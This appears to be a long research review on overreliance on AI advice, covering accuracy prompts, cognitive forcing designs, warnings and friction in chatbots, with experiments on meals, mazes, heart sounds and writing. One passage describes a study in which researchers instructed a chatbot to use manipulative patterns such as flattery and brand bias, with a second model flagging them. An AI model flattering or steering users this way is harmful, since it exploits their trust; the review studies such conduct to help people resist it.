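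Twitter did randomize another prompt, which appeared when its software flagged a draft reply as offensive and let the writer revise or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico reported in 2022 that people assigned to this prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. This is good evidence that a pause at the right moment changes what people do. However, someone rereading his own insult can see at once what is wrong with it, which is rarely true of someone reading an AI's wrong answer.

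When fact-checkers rate a post as false, Facebook labels it, warns anyone who tries to reshare it, and may show it to fewer people. Lin and colleagues looked at posts reshared by people who regularly spread misinformation and found that resharing almost stopped after the rating. The study was observational, so it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effects of the label and reduced visibility, or from the usual decline in sharing as news ages. Still, the drop was much steeper than any that general reminders have achieved, so specific warnings are probably much stronger. But someone has to check the post first, and usually nobody has checked a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

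### How quickly the effect fades

The effect of a prompt may weaken after a person sees it, which is called effect decay. Both sides of the replication dispute tested for it in their survey data by checking whether the gain in discernment shrank from the first headline to the last. Roozenbeek and colleagues showed each person 30 headlines and found weak signs of a decline (p = .052). Pennycook and Rand found almost the same result (p = .062) across eight experiments with 10,236 people, who each saw 20 to 30 headlines.

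The two groups nevertheless drew different conclusions. Roozenbeek and colleagues found some support for the idea that the prompt works mainly on the first several headlines, while Pennycook and Rand concluded that the effect lasts at least as long as the experiment. In Pennycook and Rand's data, the prompt raised discernment by 6.5 points over the first four headlines and by 4.5 points over the rest, with no sign of further decline after the fourth. The two conclusions may therefore be compatible, since the effect probably loses about a third of its strength almost immediately and then holds steady for the few minutes that a survey takes. Even the early loss matters in practice, because most posts in a real feed are not false news and the effect will often have weakened before the first falsehood appears.

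The field trials cover longer periods, but they don't show how long the effect of one prompt lasts. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement describes the Twitter message as effective over 24 hours. But the researchers averaged people's posts over those 24 hours, so the whole improvement could have come in the first few minutes after people read the message.

On Facebook, the effect was present in the first hour but undetectable over the full three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, 72.5% of the recent sharers in both groups had shared misinformation at least once. We can't tell from this when the effect ended. If each ad worked for exactly one hour, three ads would cover about three of the trial's 504 hours, and a 2.6% reduction during those hours would be too small to detect in the total. Lin and colleagues think a single prompt probably doesn't work much beyond the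 browsing session in which it appears, which is plausible but untested.

They also conclude that prompts must be frequent to be effective, because three ads a day on Twitter had a lasting effect and one a week on Facebook did not. This comparison is at most suggestive, because neither trial randomly assigned people to frequent or infrequent prompts, and the two differed in platform, audience and outcome.

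The Twitter trial is the best available test of repeated exposure. The effect did not shrink between the first day of the campaign and the last. But the researchers had made 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them, and an interface that shows the same sentence every time may work less well. According to the consensus statement, nudges seem to weaken the more often people see them. The team also did not analyze what people shared after the ads stopped, so we don't know whether weeks of prompting build a habit of checking.

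### Why AI advice is a different problem

A person who shares a headline and a person who asks a chatbot a question can both end up acting on something false, but they may do so for different reasons. The difference is easiest to see in the formula that Pennycook and colleagues use to express the inattention theory. In their model, the value to a person of sharing a post *x* is

*U*(*x*) = −*a*₁*β*<sub>F</sub>*F*(*x*) + *a*₂*β*₂*C*₂(*x*) + … + *a*<sub>k</sub>*β*<sub>k</sub>*C*<sub>k</sub>(*x*).

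Here *F*(*x*) is how false the post is, or in practice how false it seems to the person, and *β*<sub>F</sub> is how much the person dislikes sharing falsehoods. The *C* terms are the post's other qualities, such as being funny or suiting the person's politics, and each has its own *β* for how much the person cares about it. Each *a* is 1 if the person attends to that quality and 0 if not, and people can attend to only a few qualities at once. When *a*₁ is 0, the post's falsehood doesn't affect the decision, however much the person values accuracy.

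An accuracy prompt makes it more likely that *a*₁ is 1. The prompt does not seem to change *β*<sub>F</sub>, since people who saw it did not later rate accurate sharing as more important than the control group did. It also does not change *F*(*x*), because it contains no information about the post.

The man with the blood thinner already pays attention to accuracy and cares about it, or he would not have asked the chatbot. In the model, his problem is that *F*(*x*) is too low, and the prompt does not raise it.

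The headline experiments support this objection, because prompts had little effect on how people responded to false headlines that sounded true. A fluent wrong answer from a good AI system also sounds true.

The objection is weaker when people use AI to save time. A doctor may accept a flawed summary because she is thinking about her next patient, even though she knows enough to spot the mistake. Like someone scrolling through a social media feed, she isn't thinking about accuracy, so an accuracy prompt could help her too. The evidence on attention therefore probably carries over to advice that users are competent to judge but haven't looked at closely.

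The cognitive surrender experiments give a rough idea of how much prompting users to reflect could achieve. In the first experiment, when the available advice was wrong, about 14 in every 100 answers were wrong because of the chatbot, and another 54 would probably have been wrong anyway. A prompt that completely undid the chatbot's influence would therefore remove about a fifth of the errors. The puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, so the share would be lower for people with no medical knowledge answering a question about drug interactions.

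The value of a prompt also depends on what people can do with their doubt. Someone who doubts a headline can scroll on and lose nothing, but if the man doubts the chatbot, he still has a sore back and no answer. A prompt will help him only if he has another source of advice, such as a pharmacist he can call. In the field trials, prompts did not significantly reduce the sharing of other posts. That is encouraging, but failing to share a true story does little harm. Relying too little on AI advice can do much more, and experiments on sharing cannot measure that harm.

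The effects are unlikely to be the same size for AI advice, and they would be disappointingly small if they were. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and users accept 40 of the wrong ones. A reduction of 2.6% to 6.3%, the range found in the advertising trials, would prevent one to three of those 40 mistakes. Private advice also lacks the network effects that might multiply a small improvement on social media, although preventing one overdose may matter more than preventing a great many headlines from being shared.

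Pennycook and Rand found that prompts helped people more if they scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as the bat-and-ball problem. People who got every puzzle wrong still improved by 3.0 points. But if the pattern holds for AI advice, prompts will do least for the people most likely to accept a tempting wrong answer.

The news experiments may in one respect understate what an AI interface could do. An ad has to influence decisions that people make minutes or hours later, whereas a chatbot can put its question next to the answer, so it matters much less if the effect fades. When Pennycook and colleagues had people judge each headline just before deciding whether to share it, willingness to share false ones fell by about half, compared with about a tenth for the usual prompt at the start of a survey. The two figures come from different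 measures, and embarrassment may have inflated the first, but the gap is large enough to suggest that requiring a judgment at the moment of decision works better than a general reminder. Requiring a judgment is a cognitive forcing function, and even that did not stop people from sharing false headlines they believed.

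## Does making people think before they accept AI advice reduce overreliance?

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people as they make a decision, would help them notice when an AI was wrong. The technique came from medicine, where hospitals had tried checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" because many diagnostic errors come from faulty reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge.

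### The meal experiment

The 199 participants, all workers on Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor from another list. A simulated AI gave correct advice on three-quarters of the questions. On the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates. For example, it might miss the rice in a meal of salmon, rice and broccoli, and suggest replacing the broccoli.

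Designers had hoped explanations would solve this problem by letting users spot the AI's bad reasons. Explanations had mostly fallen short in earlier experiments, so Buçinca and colleagues used them as the standard to beat. In the plain designs, the suggestion appeared immediately, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. One version also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

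Three forcing designs delayed the same suggestion and explanation. In "on demand", participants had to click a button to see them. In "update", participants answered alone, then saw them and could revise their answer. In "wait", participants first saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. Each participant used two of the experiment's designs in turn, and some worked without AI for part of the time.

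| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| Made the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
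| Made the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter for the choice of ingredient, from 64% to 48%. For the whole decision, the drop from 30% to 26% could have been due to chance. Without AI, 49% of people found the right ingredient. When the AI gave wrong advice, 8% did with a plain explanation and 27% did with a forcing design, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the loss.

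Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to how well people did. The published averages suggest that this is because people did worse with forcing when the advice was right. By a rough calculation, they found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when right advice came with a plain explanation, but only about 67% of the time with forcing. Overreliance is therefore a poor measure on its own, because with an AI that is right three times out of four, a five-point loss on right advice cancels most of a 19-point gain on wrong advice.

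It is also unclear whether the forcing designs made people study the explanations more carefully, as Buçinca and colleagues had hoped. In the on-demand design, anyone who never clicked the button never saw the wrong advice, and so could avoid overreliance without evaluating anything. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, but with only three wrong suggestions per person in each design, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Other designs may well differ. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on writing with AI, reports less overreliance with a design built around assumptions than with one built around what-if questions.

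The study's average ratings only weakly support another finding it is known for, that people dislike the designs that help them most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a magazine article in Communications of the ACM, repeats this finding. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They did not find the task harder, and the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant.

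The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. The people who did best when the AI was wrong also tended to trust and like the system least. Effective designs may be unpleasant to use. It is equally possible that people trusted the AI less because they caught its mistakes, which would be a sensible reaction rather than a complaint about the interface.

### Do people fail to think, or decide that it isn't worth it?

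Buçinca and colleagues explain overreliance with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. They argue that people rarely examine each AI suggestion. People instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is, and an explanation can simply make it seem more competent. The proposed remedy is to interrupt people so that they think about the suggestion itself.

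Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think people are making a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. They weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they would gain by getting the answer right. A simplified version of the account fits in one line. Let *q* be how likely a person thinks it is that the advice is wrong, *B* what she would gain by catching the error, and *c* the effort of checking. She checks when

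*qB* > *c*.

An explanation then helps only if it makes the AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in most earlier experiments didn't, because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photograph of a meal saves little effort by checking the AI's guess for each ingredient.

On this account, a person who is forced to decide first has already done much of the work that accepting the advice would have saved. A 30-second wait makes accepting the advice slower but doesn't change how hard it is to check. The inequality also implies that people will check less as AI systems improve, because *q* falls. That may be reasonable on average, but it lets the remaining errors through.

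Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted the path. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

Highlighting made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve by themselves. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and people chose the right exit more often overall. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

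They then varied how much effort checking took. Some participants got the same path as a list of written directions ("left, left, up, right…"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with highlighting and about the same as with no explanation. To make checking easier, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version and the experiment was exploratory.

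In another experiment, people accepted wrong advice less often when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The last experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to participants, who valued them more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

These results are hard to explain if people accept wrong advice simply because they aren't thinking. Participants checked more when checking was easy or paid well, even though nobody made them stop and think. The cognitive surrender experiments give mixed support to the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward. Pay and feedback helped, as this idea predicts, but the 30-second limit made little difference, although it should have made checking harder.

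The maze experiments are most useful for showing that a good explanation has to let people check the answer, which few real explanations can do. A path through a maze proves that the exit is right, and anyone can verify it by looking. If a chatbot tells the man on a blood thinner that ibuprofen is safe because the dose is low, he has no similar way to check the reasoning, which may be easy to read and still wrong. Turning the path blue to mark an illegal move is even less realistic, since a system that can detect its own illegal move could correct the answer instead.

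Some AI advice is closer to the maze because users can check it without trusting the AI. Examples are a quotation linked to its source page, a calculation with its steps laid out, and a piece of code with a test. If the effort account is right, an interface should provide these before it adds delays.

A later study, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), compared the two remedies more directly. It gave people an AI's suggestion with no explanation, a full one, or a partial one meant to make them work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts.

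Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the effort account better, because giving people more to check the answer against helped more than making them fill in the gaps. If the main obstacle were a failure to engage, partial explanations would be expected to help most, since they demand the most thought. However, a careful person can verify the answers in both tasks, so full explanations had the same kind of advantage as in the maze.

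The two accounts partly agree. Buçinca and colleagues also say that people avoid effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues agree that forcing can change behavior. They disagree mainly about what a designer should try first. The evidence favors making checking easier wherever the interface can give users something they can check. Where it can't, forcing is one of the few options left, but thinking harder is also least likely to reveal the error in those cases.

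### When people think and still follow the AI

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote on a statistics blog in 2022 that her first reaction to studies of cognitive forcing was disappointment, because they seem to show that "all you have to do is interrupt people". She warned against an air of "small nudge, big effect" in this research. She suggested that the harder problems are probably those in which people do reason deliberately but start from beliefs that mislead them.

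Hullman proposed using the effect of forcing in such studies as a baseline, an estimate of how much people improve just by paying attention. Designers of more elaborate explanations or displays should then show that these work better than a simple interruption. The meal experiment lacks that comparison because every forcing design also came with an explanation. Its results therefore cannot show whether the explanation added anything once people had stopped to think.

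*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with heart sounds that is a good example of Hullman's harder problem. The 48 participants, most of them doctors and the rest final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half had to classify each recording before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in testing, but secretly lowered its accuracy with each block of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

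Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance overall. In the last block, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so the overreliance rates were 48% and 35%. Making people decide first may therefore have increased overreliance.

That reversal is uncertain, because each group had only 24 people and, in the last block, the sound and its visual display came from different recordings. The first answers are more informative. When people decided first, their unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly during the experiment, but their final answers got worse as the AI did. Even after doing the thinking that the design required, some of them replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

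Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own initial judgments fell as the AI made more errors, even though those judgments got no worse. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without being asked directly, that the AI had become less reliable. Answering first did not enable participants to tell whether to believe their own answer or the AI's.

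A warning might help by giving people a reason to doubt the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, from 2026, reports an experiment in which people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. The AI misled them whenever 60% of the cells were dark. In the first phase, people who had been warned that the AI could err got 32% of these images wrong, against 35% for people who hadn't been warned and 4% for people with no AI. In the second phase, the error rates were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% for people with no AI. The warning made little difference in the first phase and more in the second, but people who received it still did much worse on these images than people with no AI.

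### Advice that leaves the decision to the user

Designers can also change the advice itself. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies. Participants had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

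Without AI, participants treated the groups alike. The researchers then trained a language model to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants read its output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others read it as a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and had to decide for themselves what to do. Other participants saw the same two kinds of message from an unbiased model.

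The recommendations passed the model's bias on to the people who read them. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police became 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high if the summary said he was Muslim. Non-experts showed similar gaps (1.55 and 1.72). When the same biased model gave flags instead, neither group showed a significant gap.

A flag has a similar purpose to a cognitive forcing function, though it isn't one. People can accept a recommendation as it stands, but a flag leaves them one step to complete.

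Non-experts may have avoided the model's bias by ignoring the flags, which had no detectable effect on their decisions even when the model was unbiased and might have helped. Clinicians' behavior was more encouraging. An unbiased flag raised their odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, but a biased flag did not raise them. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable.

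The evidence that flags remove bias is also imprecise. For clinicians who saw biased flags, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of race runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so the data do not rule out a bias as large as the one recommendations caused. The researchers measured differences between groups of callers, not whether each decision was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether flags led to better decisions overall.

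Adam and colleagues did not test a forcing design, but one would probably not work well against this kind of bias. A person who thinks carefully about one call may find the advice to send the police defensible. The bias is in how the AI treats similar men across many calls, so reflecting on a single call will not reveal it.

### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing would mainly help people who already like to think. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half.

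| | Higher half: plain explanations | Higher half: forcing | Lower half: plain explanations | Lower half: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient, AI wrong | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made the best replacement, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Made the best replacement, all questions | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |

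Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped the higher half more. The difference is clearest for the whole decision when the AI was wrong, where the higher half gained nine points and the lower half only three, which was not significant. But for the choice of ingredient, the gains were 21 and 17 points, both significant. They analyzed the halves separately and did not test whether the gains differed, so a greater benefit for the higher half is plausible but not established.

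People high in need for cognition did much better on the task as a whole, but when plain explanations came with wrong advice, they found the right ingredient no more often than anyone else. They accepted the AI's wrong ingredient more often than people in the lower half did (77% against 50%), partly because the lower half more often made some other mistake. In the cognitive surrender experiments, by contrast, a higher need for cognition protected people from wrong advice. Enjoying effortful thinking probably helps only when people choose to think hard about the advice.

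Other experiments have produced conflicting results on who benefits from explanations. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such difference in their hardest mazes. Their exploratory analysis of the medium-sized mazes suggested the opposite pattern, in which highlighting made the most difference for people lowest in need for cognition. The effort account would predict this for an explanation that takes little work to check, but the result needs a proper test.

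Ability matters as well as inclination. In a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) reports that participants in the 2025 experiments engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to reason through the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI. This is discouraging for high-stakes advice, which people often seek when they cannot work out the answer alone. De Jong adds that an expert who can already judge the advice may find waiting for it tedious, while a beginner might learn from trying the problem first.

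Need for cognition also affected how people felt about forcing. In the meal experiment, people in the higher half trusted the forcing designs less than plain explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and wanted to use them less (3.44 against 3.75). The lower half showed no such dislike. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter designs might help people in the lower half and be acceptable to them, and they propose adapting the amount of forcing to the person and the question. Their data give some reason for caution, since the lower half did slightly worse across all questions with forcing (21% against 25%), although that difference could be due to chance.

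Some people may not put up with forcing outside an experiment. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine and law may accept such friction, but consumers typically abandon systems that make them think hard, even when the effort would improve their decisions. The meal experiment could not test this, because Buçinca and colleagues paid participants to finish and did not offer them a faster tool.

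## Which reflection prompts work with chatbots and writing assistants?

In most of the experiments on cognitive forcing, people accepted or rejected one short answer, such as an ingredient or an exit from a maze. A chatbot or writing assistant usually produces several paragraphs, often over many turns. A user can check most of a draft and still miss the one sentence that is wrong. Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's is also hard when the answer is an essay.

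Long text can also make people overconfident. UC Irvine (2025) reported that people trusted a language model's longer explanations more than its shorter ones, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Conversation can be persuasive too. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites a national trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation, and over 60% did so even when the recommendations were high-stakes. Much of that advice may have been good, but these rates are high for a source that sometimes gives false information.

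In principle, a conversation gives users more chances to catch a mistake because they can question the answer, but few seem to do so. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people who used ChatGPT on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

### General warnings

The easiest reflection prompt to add to a chatbot is a disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested one on 400 people, along with two other changes to a language model's advice. One of these changes highlighted uncertain parts of the reply, and the other left the answer implicit, so people had to work it out.

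These changes could reduce overreliance considerably, but mostly because people relied less on the AI even when it was right. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and it did so on the LSAT questions but not on the experiment's other task. Leaving the answer implicit helped people rely on themselves in both tasks, but they took much longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the system.

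Surprisingly, a disclaimer beat highlighting, even though highlighting points to the doubtful parts of an answer. With three interventions tested on two tasks, one good result could easily be due to chance. Other evidence on general warnings is not encouraging. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that warnings about hallucinations had weak and mixed effects in research on chatbots that organizations use to advise customers and staff. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce an AI's influence on what people chose.

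Warnings seem to change people's intentions more easily than their behavior. Yu (2026) showed older Chinese adults screenshots of a chatbot with or without safety cues. Those who saw the cues were more likely to say they would verify the answer, and did not find the screen harder to use. But they may not follow through, since verifying a medical claim takes more effort than answering a survey.

The best evidence that a general warning helps is still the image experiment described earlier, in which people adopted less of the AI's bias after being told it could err. That AI repeatedly made the same mistake on the same kind of image, so a suspicious person could notice the pattern, but a chatbot's errors are rarely so regular.

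### Warnings about a particular reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a program that warns users when a chatbot's reply looks manipulative. A separate language model checks every reply for five "dark patterns": flattery, bias toward a brand, claims to human experiences, topics slipped in without the user's asking, and harmful suggestions. When it detects one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, and a message identifies the suspected pattern and prompts the user to reconsider the exchange.

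The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and then research a presentation about social media. They instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies, each followed by a choice. In one, it warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative, which it described in one flat sentence. Both hotels were real, and participants could look them up.

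The experiment had five groups of 30 people. Two groups received warnings during the conversation. One of them could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to answer them in writing before continuing. Another two groups read a briefing about dark patterns before they started, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last group had no help.

| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed |
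|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning during the conversation, dismissible | 53.7% |
| Warning during the conversation, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning produced a significant reduction compared with no help. Half of the group without help chose the worse hotel, but only 13% of the group with dismissible warnings did.

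The researchers had predicted that the warning requiring a written reply would work best, but it did not differ significantly from either no help or the dismissible warning. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point advantage for the dismissible warning to a one-point advantage for the written reply. The experiment therefore gives no reason to require a written reply, but it doesn't show that doing so makes warnings worse.

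If the writing requirement did weaken the warning, the number of warnings may be why. The published error counts imply about 13 warnings per person, or nearly one for every two replies. About a third of them appeared on replies where the researchers had not planned any manipulation, and most of those were probably false alarms, since human coders found a dark pattern in only 2% of such replies. Someone who has to write a response to 13 warnings in half an hour, often for no good reason, will probably start typing whatever dismisses them. The researchers set no minimum length, so a single word was enough.

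There are two reasons to treat the main result with caution. First, following recommendations was a secondary outcome. The primary outcome was whether people clicked an icon to flag manipulative messages, and none of the interventions significantly increased that. Four in five participants flagged nothing. Second, following a manipulative recommendation is not necessarily overreliance, because a suggestion can be sensible even if it comes with a compliment. People followed recommendations most often (77%) when the chatbot flattered them. The measure also leaves out ordinary replies, so it cannot show whether the warnings put people off good suggestions.

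Even so, an 18-point reduction is large compared with the effects of general reminders, plausibly because the warning appeared just before the choice and identified a possible problem with that particular reply. Facebook's warnings on posts that fact-checkers had rated false shared these features. Here a second AI did the checking, which costs far less than employing fact-checkers. It could detect flattery from the text of the reply alone, but to catch factual errors, such as a wrong claim about a drug interaction, it would need to have more knowledge than the chatbot, or at least make different mistakes.

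### Questions about the AI's plan

Some AI systems show a plan of steps before they write a draft. Designers can then prompt users to reflect on the plan, which is much shorter than the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

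Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then answered a question about assumptions, picking a step and saying what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. Another group answered what-if questions, picking the most important step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted feedback as overreliance if it accepted work that contained a planted error.

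The assumption question led to significantly less overreliance than the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, which is the comparison that matters to a designer deciding whether to add a question at all. Adding the what-if questions to the assumption question did not help. Underreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the control group, which is a good sign, but those differences were not significant.

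A further analysis makes the result harder to interpret. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the assumption question appeared to make people's feedback *less* accurate, with odds of a correct judgment less than half those in the control group. The adjusted results rank the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw percentages, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. They also show people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw percentages show them doing worse.

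One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis accidentally treated correct judgments as incorrect and vice versa. If so, the assumption question significantly outperformed no question, but otherwise it may do harm. The published results don't show which is true, so the experiment supports choosing assumption questions over what-if questions, but not yet over asking no question.

Questions about assumptions might work because they came with suggested answers, which gave participants something specific to compare with the source material. The researchers had generated these answers for each step with a language model. In a separate set of interviews, one person went back to a step after seeing the question and realized that the AI seemed to assume it had information that the source did not contain. The question made the error easier to find, which fits the effort account from the maze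 experiments. It also helped that the researchers had put every error in the plan. Questions about the plan would not reveal an invented quotation in a draft based on a sound plan.

### Making the conversation harder

Designers can also put friction into every turn of a conversation. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six ways of doing this. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs, one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After each paragraph, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.0.

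| Design | What the writer has to do | Increase in sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Answer the chatbot's questions, since it gives no answers | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Write a prompt of at least 20 words, for a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
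| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys at once to see the reply | 1.00 |
| No AI | Write the paragraph alone | 2.71 |

When participants tried to recall their writing at the end of the session, they remembered 38% of the paragraph they wrote with the ordinary chatbot and 88% of the one they wrote alone. All the designs except User Echo improved recall. Elenchus came closest to writing alone, at about 78%, which is not surprising because it only asks questions and leaves people to write the paragraph themselves.

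All six designs increased workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot, with which people spent about three minutes per paragraph. Think Multiplier took more than twice as long. On average, all six also took longer than writing without AI, so people who wanted to stay involved in writing a paragraph of 50 to 80 words would have saved time by writing it without AI. Designs that add friction might compare better on longer work that people could not easily do alone, but Chen and Gero did not test that.

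The interviews are more informative than the averages because they show what participants spent the extra effort on. Some found that Elenchus suggested useful directions to think in, but one who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it found its questions frustrating. Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal mostly made people struggle with the interface. One participant was too busy dealing with "this sudden loss of info" to develop any ideas. Another got past Think Multiplier's minimum length by adding strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and a third pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts.

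Of the six designs, User Echo is the closest to deciding first. It increased frustration the least, and in interviews it was the second most common choice for the design that made the writing feel most like the participant's own. But it was the only design that did not improve recall. Drafting an answer may preserve a person's opinion without making her read the AI's version closely. The differences among the six designs are uncertain because the study had only 24 participants.

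Chen and Gero did not plant any errors, so their study did not directly measure overreliance. Remembering a paragraph suggests that a person paid attention to it, and people who pay attention may catch more mistakes, but they may also remember false claims better.

### Feedback on how people use the AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had people reflect on their own habits instead of the AI's answer. In their experiment, 704 British adults practiced fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. Most could use a chatbot during practice. It explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if they asked for it.

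After each problem, some participants saw a short message that a language model had written about their use of the chatbot. It described how much of the work they had handed over, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding on the next problem. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they worked alone or with general guidance, five if they asked for an intermediate result, and one if they asked for the full answer. A third group received both the messages and this scoring.

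The messages roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer to a problem. People asked for it on about 12% of problems with the messages and 17% without them. Those who saw the messages also did better on the test, getting about 66% of answers correct, compared with 60% for those who used the chatbot without them. People who had practiced without any AI scored 65%, so the messages seem to have offset whatever practice people lost by using the chatbot.

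The points in Maier and colleagues' experiment made no detectable difference, whereas pay and feedback in the cognitive surrender experiments made people much better at rejecting wrong advice. The points had no cash value, which may fully explain why the results differed.

This is one of the stronger experiments on reflection prompts because it was large and preregistered, and it measured what people could do afterwards rather than their opinions of the interface. The feedback also left people free to use the AI as they liked. Maier and colleagues point out that chatbots that withhold answers can discourage weaker students, and that users may work around the restriction.

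But the study did not test overreliance. The researchers had set up the chatbot carefully, and every number it gave in their final checks was correct, so users would have been right to accept its answers. The messages taught people to do more of the work themselves. That could protect them from a wrong answer about fractions, which they can learn to work out in an hour. It would do much less for the man on a blood thinner, who needs a correct answer today and isn't trying to learn pharmacology.

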